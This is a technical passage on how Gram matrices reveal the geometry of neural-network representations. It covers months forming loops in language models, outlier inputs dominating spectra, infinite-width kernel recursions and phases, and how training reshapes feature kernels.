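Real models come close to this example. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is", followed by each month in turn, and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). The centred Gram matrix had the wrapped band, and the months lay in order around a loop in the two leading directions. They found the same structure in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent single words) computed from English Wikipedia.

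Karkada and colleagues trace the loop to word statistics. If the rate at which two months appear near each other, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, the table of these rates has the shifted-row form. Word-embedding methods roughly choose vectors whose inner products match such a table, so the Gram matrix has that form too. The loop remained even when they set all the month-to-month rates to the level expected by chance. Seasonal words such as "ski" appear more often near some months than others, and ten such words were enough to recover the months' order. The mathematical account covers only word embeddings, and the evidence that it extends to Gemma is the resemblance.

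In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how closely the months fit the theory in a 17-million-token Wikipedia sample. The first four eigenvalues came in approximate pairs. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, where perfect circles would give 30 and 60. After alignment, the cosine between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

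Other sets of inputs give other spectra. Storan and colleagues reanalysed language-model activations for stars and other celestial objects, which earlier researchers had described as lying on a sphere. In five of the seven models, they found eigenvectors in groups of three, five and seven, which match spherical harmonics, the equivalents on a sphere of sine waves on a circle. A plain sphere needs only three eigenvectors, so the surface must bend through extra dimensions, as the months' loop does. They also predicted that the 24 major and minor chords should form two interleaved circles, and found them in chord statistics from 371 Bach chorales and in ChordBERT, a model trained on chord sequences. The ChordBERT result is weaker evidence because they derived the prediction from the Gram matrix of the same activations.

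Karkada and colleagues found that the years from 1700 to 2020 lie on an open curve, as years do not wrap around. Gemma's matrix for the years also had bright off-diagonal lines. The model reads each digit as a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve had kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

The same group mapped eigenvectors by colouring each of the 48 contiguous US states according to its entry. Most of the leading patterns varied smoothly across the country, much as a model based only on distance predicted. Gemma's first pattern was instead strong for states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, and the researchers left it out of their figure because it reflected tokenisation rather than meaning. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue can therefore reflect an incidental feature of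 how the inputs are written.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, collects many more examples, including loops for weekdays and smooth surfaces for colours. It also describes an experiment that tested whether a network uses such a curve, which a Gram matrix alone cannot show. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car in a valley and found that the feature vectors formed a curve ordered by the car's position. Moving the activations along this curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hill, but moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve often garbled the image. Distances computed from K are measured along straight lines, which can cross regions that no real input occupies.

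### A few inputs can dominate

Suppose a probe set produces 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and one more vector, perpendicular to all of them, of length 10. K is then diagonal, with 100 diagonal entries of 1 and one of 100. The squared entries add up to 100 + 10,000, so one input out of 101 accounts for 99% of the total. The participation ratio is 200²/10,100, or about 4, whereas it would be 100 without the long vector.

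Centring the vectors hardly reduces the imbalance. The long vector's diagonal entry falls only to about 98, and its row and column still account for 99% of the sum of squared entries. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the imbalance but discards the lengths. It is safer to compute the spectrum with and without the longest vectors and report both.

In an early case from image classifiers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that large networks contain long runs of layers with nearly identical representations. These runs appear as blocks in a table that compares every pair of layers, whereas the blocks in the photograph example were groups of inputs. The comparisons used CKA, the cosine between two centred Gram matrices treated as vectors. The blocks appeared where one principal component dominated the layers' variance, but that component differed between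 training runs.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small number of images. In one 164-layer network, a few images with blue backgrounds had much longer activation vectors than the rest, all pointing in similar directions. In a second network, which differed only in its random seed, images with white backgrounds had this effect. Plain blue or white images produced even longer vectors in the corresponding network. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest projections on the first component removed the blocks in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The high similarity scores between layers mostly reflected the same few images dominating each layer.

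Language models have a more extreme version of this problem. In the middle layers of many models, one token, usually the first in the text, has a far longer feature vector than any other. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of K when the inputs are the tokens of a single text. Let M be the squared length of the long vector and R the sum of the other squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum, over all directions, of the sum of the vectors' squared coordinates along that direction. Along the long vector's own direction, this sum is M + αR, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the long one. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least M + αR, while all the eigenvalues together sum to M + R. If the first of 1,000 tokens has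 a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, one eigenvalue holds at least 99.9% of the total, whatever the remaining tokens mean.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The spectrum collapsed at the same layers where the first token's length rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. To test the cause, they deleted one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within twice that of the other tokens. The entropy of the spectrum, which is zero when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

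Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in models from several families the long vector arises abruptly at a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, their main case, it then kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, even for texts from different tasks. If a researcher represents each text by the average of its token vectors, that average may consist mostly of this near-constant vector, so that all texts look alike. Centring removes the constant part if the texts have equal numbers of tokens. Otherwise, averaging divides the long vector by different numbers, and the leading eigenvector may sort the texts by length. Using the last token's vector instead of the average, as Karkada and colleagues did, usually avoids the problem.

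### Simple properties take up more variance

One property of the inputs can also dominate K when no single input does. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 binary digits, each through its own output. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property alone could predict.

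In *Representation biases*, a later discussion of the same experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the two leading principal components showed two clean clusters, divided by the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property recovered only when they kept at least four components.

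The network's answers about the hard property still depended on that property's small share of the variance. In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with the hard property. This flipped the network's answer about that property for every test input and left its answers about the easy property unchanged. Flipping the easy answers required a larger shift.

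The imbalance is larger still in K. Suppose that a layer stores the easy property as +a or −a along one direction and the hard property as +b or −b along a perpendicular one. If eᵢ and hᵢ are the signs for input i, then

Kᵢⱼ = a²eᵢeⱼ + b²hᵢhⱼ.

When the two properties are balanced and uncorrelated, they contribute to the variance in the ratio a² to b², but to the squared entries of K in the ratio a⁴ to b⁴. A tenfold difference in variance therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in the squared entries. A readout can compensate by giving the hard direction a weight about three times as large. An analyst who ranks properties by their share of K would wrongly conclude that the hard property hardly matters to the network.

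Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant digits, which closed the gap when combined with training on the hard property first. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, properties that came earlier in the model's output tended to take up more variance.

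The direction of the bias can vary. In one set of experiments on image networks with shortcut connections between layers, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although shape was harder to learn. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard property accounted for slightly more variance by the end. This makes the share of variance even less useful as a guide to importance, because an analyst cannot correct for a bias whose direction depends on the training set-up.

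### Factorising a similarity matrix

Eigenvectors are also awkward to interpret because they must be perpendicular and each may mix several properties. Other axes might be more meaningful, but rotating the features leaves K unchanged, so K alone cannot identify those axes. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice by adding an assumption. Its method approximates a similarity matrix S by WWᵀ, where W has one row per input, few columns, and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that an input can have to some degree or lack, and sharing a dimension can only make two inputs more similar.

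The toy layer with feature vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) shows why requiring non-negative entries can fix the axes. The first and third vectors have an inner product of zero, so without negative entries they cannot both be nonzero in the same column. With only two columns, each must lie on its own axis. The second vector is halfway between them, so it must be (1, 1). Only the order of the columns can still change. The requirement rules out the 45-degree rotation because it produces a negative entry.

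Assuming non-negativity does not always determine the axes. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) stay non-negative under a small rotation. The result also depends on the number of columns. With three columns, the toy layer's first input could be (1.41, 1.41, 0) and its third (0, 0, 2), which splits one dimension into two. In simulations, Mahner and colleagues recovered the true dimensions accurately when each input had only a few of them, and less accurately when the dimensions overlapped heavily.

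To choose the number of columns, they hide some entries of S, fit W to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the hidden entries. They limit how many entries the fit uses, because in a matrix of low rank the visible entries can determine the hidden ones exactly, and extra columns would then not make the predictions worse. They warn that extra dimensions may look meaningful even when they only fit noise. The fitting procedure can stop at different solutions, so they run it 30 times from random starting points and keep the most typical result.

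Mahner and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including human similarity judgements, brain recordings and activations from the image model CLIP. The method produced between 2 and 268 dimensions, which reproduced a median of 88% of the variation in the densely sampled matrices. For CLIP, the dimensions included colours and whether an object is alive. People chose these names after looking at the images with the highest values on each dimension.

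Factorisation may also help detect properties that account for little variance. Mahner and colleagues tested this on noisy similarity matrices simulated from known dimensions. Correlating a dimension's own similarity table with the full matrix, as in RSA, often missed dimensions that contributed little. They detected these dimensions much more reliably when they factorised the matrix first. However, they gave the method the correct number of dimensions, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate.

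The method requires a matrix without negative entries, but many layers have activations of both signs, which can make dot products negative. For these layers, Mahner and colleagues replace the dot product with the Gaussian kernel, which is always positive. The dimensions then describe similarities under that kernel and need not correspond to directions in the layer. Some geometries also have no natural axes. For example, if the months were arranged in a circle and the method sorted them into four overlapping seasons, moving every season forward by a month would fit the matrix equally well.

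## How an untrained layer transforms the Gram matrix

Networks usually start with random weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the distribution of the next layer's activations depends on the current layer only through its Gram matrix K. The directions of the unit axes, which K omits, therefore don't matter before training, although the later layers of a trained network may depend on them. If the next layer is also very wide, its Gram matrix is almost the same for every draw of the weights, so a researcher can calculate it from K without building the network.

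### From one Gram matrix to the next

Take a layer of d units with feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ. Inner products grow with the number of units, so the Gram matrix divided by the width, G = K/d, is easier to work with. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, called its pre-activation, and then applies a nonlinear function ψ. Suppose the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance s/d, and the constant is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance β.

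Write hᵢ for the unit's pre-activation on input i, multiply hᵢ by hⱼ, and average over the random weights. Products of two different weights average to zero because the weights are independent, and the square of each weight averages to s/d. This leaves

E[hᵢhⱼ] = s·Gᵢⱼ + β.

Sums of independent Gaussian numbers are Gaussian, so the pre-activations h₁, …, hₙ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariances above determine their distribution completely, and these covariances depend on the feature vectors only through G. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to rewrite whole models as chains of Gram matrices, without feature vectors.

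The new layer has N units, each with its own independent weights. Its scaled Gram matrix G′ is an average over these units:

G′ᵢⱼ = (1/N)·(sum over units of ψ(hᵢ)ψ(hⱼ)).

The N terms are independent draws of the same random quantity, so their average approaches its expected value as N grows. This expected value depends only on the variances of hᵢ and hⱼ and their covariance, and therefore only on Gᵢᵢ, Gⱼⱼ and Gᵢⱼ. In the limit of infinite width, G′ is therefore a fixed function of G. Applying this function repeatedly, starting from the inner products of the raw inputs, gives the Gram matrix of every layer. The layer needs to be wide only so that the average is close to its expected value. Given the previous layer, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at any width.

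Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017) proved in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* that wide ReLU layers have the same kernel as with Gaussian weights, up to scale, whenever rotations leave the weight distribution unchanged and its variance is finite. The same kernel is a good approximation for a large class of other distributions with independent, mean-zero weights, if the input has many coordinates and no small group of them dominates.

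### The ReLU rule

For ReLU units without constants, the expected value has a simple formula. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived it while looking for kernels that imitate large networks. If two inputs are at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between their new feature vectors is

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

With s = 2, the layer also preserves lengths on average. A different s multiplies the whole Gram matrix by a constant without changing the angles.

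For perpendicular inputs, we can check the formula by hand. The two pre-activations are then independent. If each has variance 1, the average of max(0, h) is 1/√(2π), so the average product of the two activations is 1/(2π). The average of max(0, h)² is ½, because the ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. The new cosine is the ratio of these numbers, 1/π, or about 0.32. ReLU activations are never negative, so vectors that began at right angles now overlap. Putting 0.32 back into the formula gives 0.49, and the next layer gives 0.60:

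| Layer | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° |

All other pairs of inputs with different directions also converge. Subtracting cos θ from the formula shows that each layer raises the cosine by (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, which is positive for every angle above zero. Even two opposite inputs, with a cosine of −1, become perpendicular after one layer, because no unit is active for both. The cosine keeps rising but can't exceed 1, and the increase vanishes only at θ = 0, so 1 is the only possible limit. For small angles the increase is about θ³/(3π), so the angle shrinks slowly, roughly as 3π divided by the number of layers.

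If all the inputs have length 1, the Gram matrix approaches a matrix of ones as depth increases. Its only large eigenvalue corresponds to the constant vector, and the centred matrix shrinks towards zero. Tsuchida and colleagues describe this as a loss of information and argue that it makes deep networks hard to train, although the infinite-width formula loses no information at any finite depth. The new cosine is an increasing function of the old one, so the most similar pair stays the most similar, and we could invert the function to recover the original angles. But the differences between inputs become small relative to what all inputs share, so noise can easily hide them.

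### Ordered and chaotic phases

Other nonlinear functions can push inputs apart. One example is a unit that outputs +1 for a positive pre-activation and −1 for a negative one. Two Gaussian pre-activations whose correlation is cos θ have opposite signs with probability θ/π, so the new cosine is 1 − 2θ/π. If the cosine starts at 0.9, successive layers reduce it to 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34, and it tends to 0. A ReLU layer would raise 0.9 to 0.91.

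The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, acts almost like the +1/−1 unit when the weights are very large and is nearly linear when they are small. The constants pull inputs together, because each unit adds the same constant to its pre-activation for every input. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out which effect is stronger. They first tracked the diagonal of the Gram matrix and found that the lengths settle at a fixed value, often within four layers. After that, a single function gives the cosine at each layer from the cosine at the layer before.

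A cosine of 1 is always a fixed point of this function, since identical inputs stay identical. The function's slope at 1, χ, determines whether nearly identical inputs move together or apart. It equals s times the average squared slope of ψ over the distribution of pre-activations. If χ is below 1, small differences shrink at each layer and every pair of inputs converges, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, χ is above 1, so small differences grow and cosines settle at some value below 1.

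Poole and colleagues checked the predictions against simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, which matched closely. Cosines took about 20 layers to settle, much longer than lengths did. They also fed random networks a circle of inputs, similar to the loop that months form in a language model. The circle became a tangled curve that spread over more and more dimensions when the weights were large, and it contracted when they were small.

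The chaotic phase also loses the geometry of the inputs. As depth increases, all pairs of distinct inputs approach the same cosine, whether they are two photographs of the same dog or photographs of a dog and a lorry. The Gram matrix of a sufficiently deep layer has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, so any blocks or bands in the input matrix disappear in both phases.

The closer χ is to 1, the more layers the original geometry survives. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer et al., 2016) showed that the distance between a cosine and its limit eventually decays as exp(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1, the boundary called the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite and the decay is slower than exponential. ReLU networks with s = 2 are exactly on this boundary,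 because the ReLU has slope 1 for half of the pre-activations and 0 for the rest. Their angles therefore shrink only in proportion to 1/l.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained fully connected networks of many depths on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training succeeded when the depth was not much larger than ξ and failed in much deeper networks. The same slope χ also controls the gradients, which shrink as they pass back through the layers in the ordered phase and grow in the chaotic phase. The experiment therefore supports the depth scale as a predictor of trainability, but it doesn't separate the effect of collapsing angles from that of vanishing gradients. Dropout removes the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. It switches off different units for two copies of the same input, so a cosine of 1 is no longer a fixed point, and ξ stays finite for every choice of weights.

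### A distribution over functions

The recursion also describes what an untrained network computes. Suppose the output is one more random weighted sum, with no nonlinear function after it. By the argument above, its values on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that come from the last hidden layer's Gram matrix. At infinite width, this matrix is the same for every draw of the earlier weights, so each random initialisation gives one function drawn from a Gaussian process (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

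The last kernel determines the whole distribution of a random network's outputs. We can use it to calculate how likely the network is to give two inputs similar outputs, or how quickly its output tends to vary along a path between them. With training data, we can also use it to make predictions by kernel regression. The kernel depends only on the network's design and the inner products of the raw inputs. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change those inner products, so a fully connected random network would still have the same distribution of outputs.

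But the kernel does not determine the function of any particular network. The two perpendicular inputs in the table have a cosine of 0.60 at the third hidden layer, so outputs read from that layer have a correlation of 0.60 across random networks. One network might give 1.2 and 0.4, and another −0.3 and 0.8, although their last hidden layers have the same Gram matrix. The outputs have opposite signs in about 29% of networks, because a cosine of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, which is 29% of 180. After 100 layers, this share falls to about 3%. For inputs of equal length, a very deep random ReLU network is therefore close to a constant function, but the constant differs between networks.

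### Fluctuations at finite width

A real layer has finitely many units, so its Gram matrix varies between random draws of its weights. For perpendicular inputs of length 1 and a ReLU layer with s = 2, the scaled inner product has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.95/√N, which is 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and nearly 0.1 at a width of 100. Yang and colleagues give the full distribution for deep Gaussian processes, related models whose features are Gaussian given the previous layer's Gram matrix. Each new matrix follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of an average of products of Gaussian vectors, and its spread also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

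Deviations accumulate with depth because each layer adds its own to those from the previous layer. Jakub and Nica (2023) calculated this effect for ReLU networks in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. For small angles, one layer of width n changes ln(sin² θ) by −2θ/(3π) − 2/n on average, with a variance of about 8/n. The first term is the shrinkage at infinite width. The second is an extra shrinkage by a constant factor per layer, so in finite-width networks, angles eventually fall exponentially with depth l instead of as 1/l.

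In a test of the formula, two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians were fed into 5,000 random networks of width 256. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated angles from the formula's prediction. At this width, the standard deviation of ln(sin² θ) is about 0.18 for one layer, which corresponds to about 9% of the angle. Over 30 layers it reaches roughly 1, so the angle in a typical network differs from the central value by a factor of about 1.6. The infinite-width rule predicts no spread, and the angle it gives is more than a tenth too large.

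Tsuchida and colleagues found that random networks with 1,000 units per layer closely followed the infinite-width curves at depths of up to 128 layers. Their results look different from the deviations above mainly because they plotted cosines. At layer 128 the predicted angle is about 4 degrees and its cosine is 0.998. Increasing the angle by a factor of 1.6 would lower the cosine by less than 0.01, which is hard to see on a plot. The infinite-width rule is therefore accurate for the entries of K but can be badly wrong for the small distances between inputs, which are what remains after centring.

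Jakub and Nica conclude that the infinite-width approximation fails when depth is comparable to width. They also trained 45 network designs ten times each on three image sets, with one pass through the data. Designs with smaller predicted angles tended to be less accurate. On MNIST, networks with ten layers of width 100 reached 94% accuracy, while designs with depth 50 and width 50 averaged 24%. Because training was so short, the comparison shows which designs learn quickly, and longer training might narrow the gap.

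### Attention layers

The recursion fails for the attention layers of transformers, however wide they are. An attention head turns its scores, the inner products between queries and keys, into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. With random weights and the usual scaling by 1/√n, a score remains random, with a Gaussian distribution, as the width n grows, instead of settling to a fixed number. The covariance between the score of tokens i and j and that of tokens k and l is proportional to GᵢₖGⱼₗ, a product of two Gram matrix entries. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses this covariance rule.

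The previous Gram matrix therefore determines the distribution of the scores but not their values, and the next Gram matrix depends on the values. Suppose a text has two tokens with perpendicular feature vectors, and G has ones on its diagonal. If a head gives both tokens equal scores when computing its output for the first token, the attention weights are ½ and ½, and the scaled squared length of that output is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If the scores differ by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the scaled squared length is 0.79. Both outcomes are common, however wide the layer is.

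In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved that the output of an infinitely wide attention layer is Gaussian for given attention scores, but has heavier tails when averaged over the scores. They simulated two-head layers with four tokens at widths from 16 to 1,024, and the output distribution steadily approached the predicted one as width increased.

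Earlier theories restored a fixed recursion by changing the layer. One approach lets the number of heads go to infinity, so the random scores average out. Another divides the scores by n instead of √n, which sends them all to zero, so every token attends equally to every other. Sakai and colleagues object that practical models have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their width, and that a head with equal attention no longer compares tokens. Assuming infinitely many heads is still useful because it gives explicit formulas. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026), for example, derives kernel recursions in this limit for attention networks that operate on graphs. For a finite number of heads, the result of Sakai and colleagues covers one layer, and they leave stacks of attention layers as an open problem.

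### Trained weights

Training undermines the first step of the argument because it adjusts the weights together in response to the same data. Products of different weights then no longer average to zero, so the next Gram matrix can depend on the directions that K omits. Wide networks with independent, symmetric weights all have nearly the same kernel, so Tsuchida and colleagues conclude that a trained network that performs much better than these networks must have weights of another kind.

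Yang and colleagues observed the change when they fitted a deep Gaussian process with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to 50 data points about yachts. Its Gram matrices closely matched the infinite-width recursion before fitting, but were very different afterwards. Yang and colleagues also show that this change can't happen in the standard infinite-width limit, because the hidden layers' Gram matrices stay at the values given by the recursion, whatever the training targets are.

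## How training changes the Gram matrix

Training can greatly change a network's outputs while barely changing the Gram matrices of its hidden layers, or it can change those matrices substantially to reflect the task. For a given network design, which of these happens depends largely on the scale of the output and of the initial weights.

### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units, and its output is a weighted sum of their activations divided by √N. The readout weights are random, with size about 1, and are equally likely to be positive or negative. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent can shift each activation by about 1/√N, up or down according to the sign of its readout weight. Each unit then adds about 1/N to the output, for a total of 1. An entry of the scaled Gram matrix averages products of activations over the units, so the upward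 and downward shifts nearly cancel and the entry changes by only about 1/N. With 10,000 units, each activation changes by about 0.01 and each entry by about 0.0001.

In this lazy regime, the network stays close to its linear approximation at initialisation, and training amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Huang and Deng compare the network to a physical system that responds to a force without reorganising itself. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) notes that each layer's representational similarity matrix stays constant throughout learning in this limit. Comparing the matrices before and after training would therefore reveal nothing about the learned task.

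If the output is divided by N instead of √N, each activation has to shift by about 1 to have the same effect, and the entries of the Gram matrix change by a similar amount. This is called the feature-learning or rich regime. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) covers both regimes by dividing the output by γ₀N. Activations then move by about γ₀, and Gram matrix entries move by about γ₀² when γ₀ is small. Dividing by √N corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√N, which approaches zero as the width grows. Small initial weights also favour feature learning, because the features must grow before the network can produce outputs of the right size.

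### How the targets enter K

A two-layer linear network shows what the Gram matrix gains. Its feature vectors are hᵢ = Wxᵢ and its outputs are fᵢ = a·hᵢ, where W holds the first layer's weights and a the readout. Suppose the inputs xᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, so that their own Gram matrix is the identity. Write eᵢ = yᵢ − fᵢ for the error on input i, whose target is yᵢ. Gradient descent in small steps on half the sum of squared errors gives

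dhᵢ/dt = eᵢa and da/dt = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + … + eₙhₙ.

If the weights start small, the outputs are close to zero and each error is close to its target. Training therefore pushes every feature vector along the same direction a, at a speed proportional to its target. The feature vector of example i approaches yᵢv, where v is the same for all examples, so K approaches |v|²yyᵀ, a multiple of the Gram matrix of the targets.

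For example, give two photographs of dogs the target 1 and two of lorries the target −1. Before training, the two dogs are no more alike than a dog and a lorry. Afterwards, if the initial weights were tiny, K has entries of ½ within each class and −½ between classes. For a very wide network with initial weights of ordinary size, Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the final scaled Gram matrix

I + (√(1 + γ₀²|y|²) − 1)·yyᵀ/|y|²,

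where I is the identity matrix. For the four photographs, |y| = 2, and the formula gives:

| γ₀ | Diagonal entries | Entry for the two dogs | Cosine between the two dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 10.75 | 9.75 | 0.91 |

All four networks fit the targets exactly.

The yyᵀ component appears early. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, show that the direction of the features settles after a time that does not depend on the size of the initial weights. The error starts to fall later, after a delay that grows logarithmically as the initial weights get smaller. They call this silent alignment. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. A kernel built from the network's gradients aligned with the labels by about time 50,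 but the error did not begin to fall until about time 300. With unwhitened images, the two stages were less distinct, and the kernel was still changing direction while the error fell.

With several outputs, Y has one column per output, and the targets' Gram matrix is YYᵀ. The network learns the patterns in YYᵀ one at a time, strongest first. In a linear network trained from tiny weights on whitened inputs, K ends up with the eigenvectors of YYᵀ but the square roots of its eigenvalues, so K is exactly proportional to YYᵀ only if all the patterns are equally strong. For example, a pattern whose eigenvalue in YYᵀ is a hundredth of the largest has an eigenvalue in K that is a tenth of K's largest.

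The change in the Gram matrix also depends on how similar the inputs are to one another. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated that a single gradient step in an infinitely wide linear network adds a multiple of KₓyyᵀKₓ to the Gram matrix of every hidden layer, where Kₓ is the scaled Gram matrix of the inputs and y is the vector of targets. Entry i of Kₓy is the sum of all the targets, each weighted by its input's similarity to input i. The step can therefore increase the inner product between two inputs' features because the inputs that resemble them share a label. The added term is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + ℓ² at layer ℓ, so it is 14 times as large at the third layer as at the first, and 385 times as large at the tenth.

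In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) tracked the feature Gram matrix K throughout training, assuming the readout is always optimal for the current features. Their inputs have two binary properties, such as shape and colour. When the inputs and targets have suitable symmetries, each pattern in K grows at a rate proportional to the product of its eigenvalues in the input and target Gram matrices, so a pattern absent from either one does not grow.

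Yang, Saxe and Latham used this result to predict whether the difference between a square and a circle points in the same direction for red and for blue shapes. The two directions are identical if K has no pattern for the combination of shape and colour. After training, the ratio of this pattern's strength to the shape pattern's strength is the geometric mean of the same ratio in the inputs and in the targets. If the ratio is 1 in the inputs and 1/9 in the targets, it ends at 1/3, and the cosine between the two difference vectors is 0.5. In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the targets less.

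Whether the Gram matrix comes to align with the targets during training depends on the learning rule. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) compares gradient descent with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Under the Hebbian rule, the Gram matrix grew in overall scale but did not align with the targets.

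### Within-class collapse

As γ₀ increases in the table, the cosine between the two dogs approaches 1, the limit at which both have the same feature vector. Classifiers can come close to this state in their last hidden layer if training continues long after they classify every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this effect neural collapse in 2020.

In full neural collapse, all training images in a class have the same feature vector, and the class means are equally far from one another. If the C classes are of equal size and the vectors are centred and scaled to length 1, K has entries of 1 within classes and −1/(C − 1) between them. Up to scale, this is the centred YYᵀ when Y has one column per class. With ten classes, K has nine equal non-zero eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 9, whatever the width of the layer. K contains no information about the training images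 except their labels, so no readout from that layer could tell one training image of a dog from another.

### Feature kernels and gradient kernels

The equations for the linear network above include the readout a and the errors as well as the feature vectors. Bordelon and Pehlevan generalise this description to deep nonlinear networks. They describe the state of training by inner products, using two families of kernels in place of the individual weights.

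The feature kernel Φˡ is the scaled Gram matrix of layer l's activations, written G in the account of untrained networks above. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead use G for the gradient kernel. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output for input i with respect to the pre-activations of layer l, rescaled so that its entries stay about the same size at any width. The entry Gˡᵢⱼ is the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ divided by the width. It is large if the same small change to the layer's pre-activations would have similar effects on the outputs for both inputs.

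The two kernels combine in the tangent kernel Θ, whose entries are the inner products of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights. The gradient for a single weight is the activation at the start of the connection times the output's sensitivity to the pre-activation at its end. When we multiply these gradients for two inputs and sum over all the connections between two layers, the sum factorises into an inner product of activations and an inner product of sensitivities. Adding up the layers gives

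Θᵢⱼ = G¹ᵢⱼΦ⁰ᵢⱼ + G²ᵢⱼΦ¹ᵢⱼ + … + Gᴸ⁺¹ᵢⱼΦᴸᵢⱼ

for a network with L hidden layers. Φ⁰ is the scaled Gram matrix of the inputs, and every entry of Gᴸ⁺¹ is 1 because the output has no further layers above it. Under gradient descent on squared error, the output for input i changes at the rate Θᵢ₁e₁ + Θᵢ₂e₂ + … + Θᵢₙeₙ.

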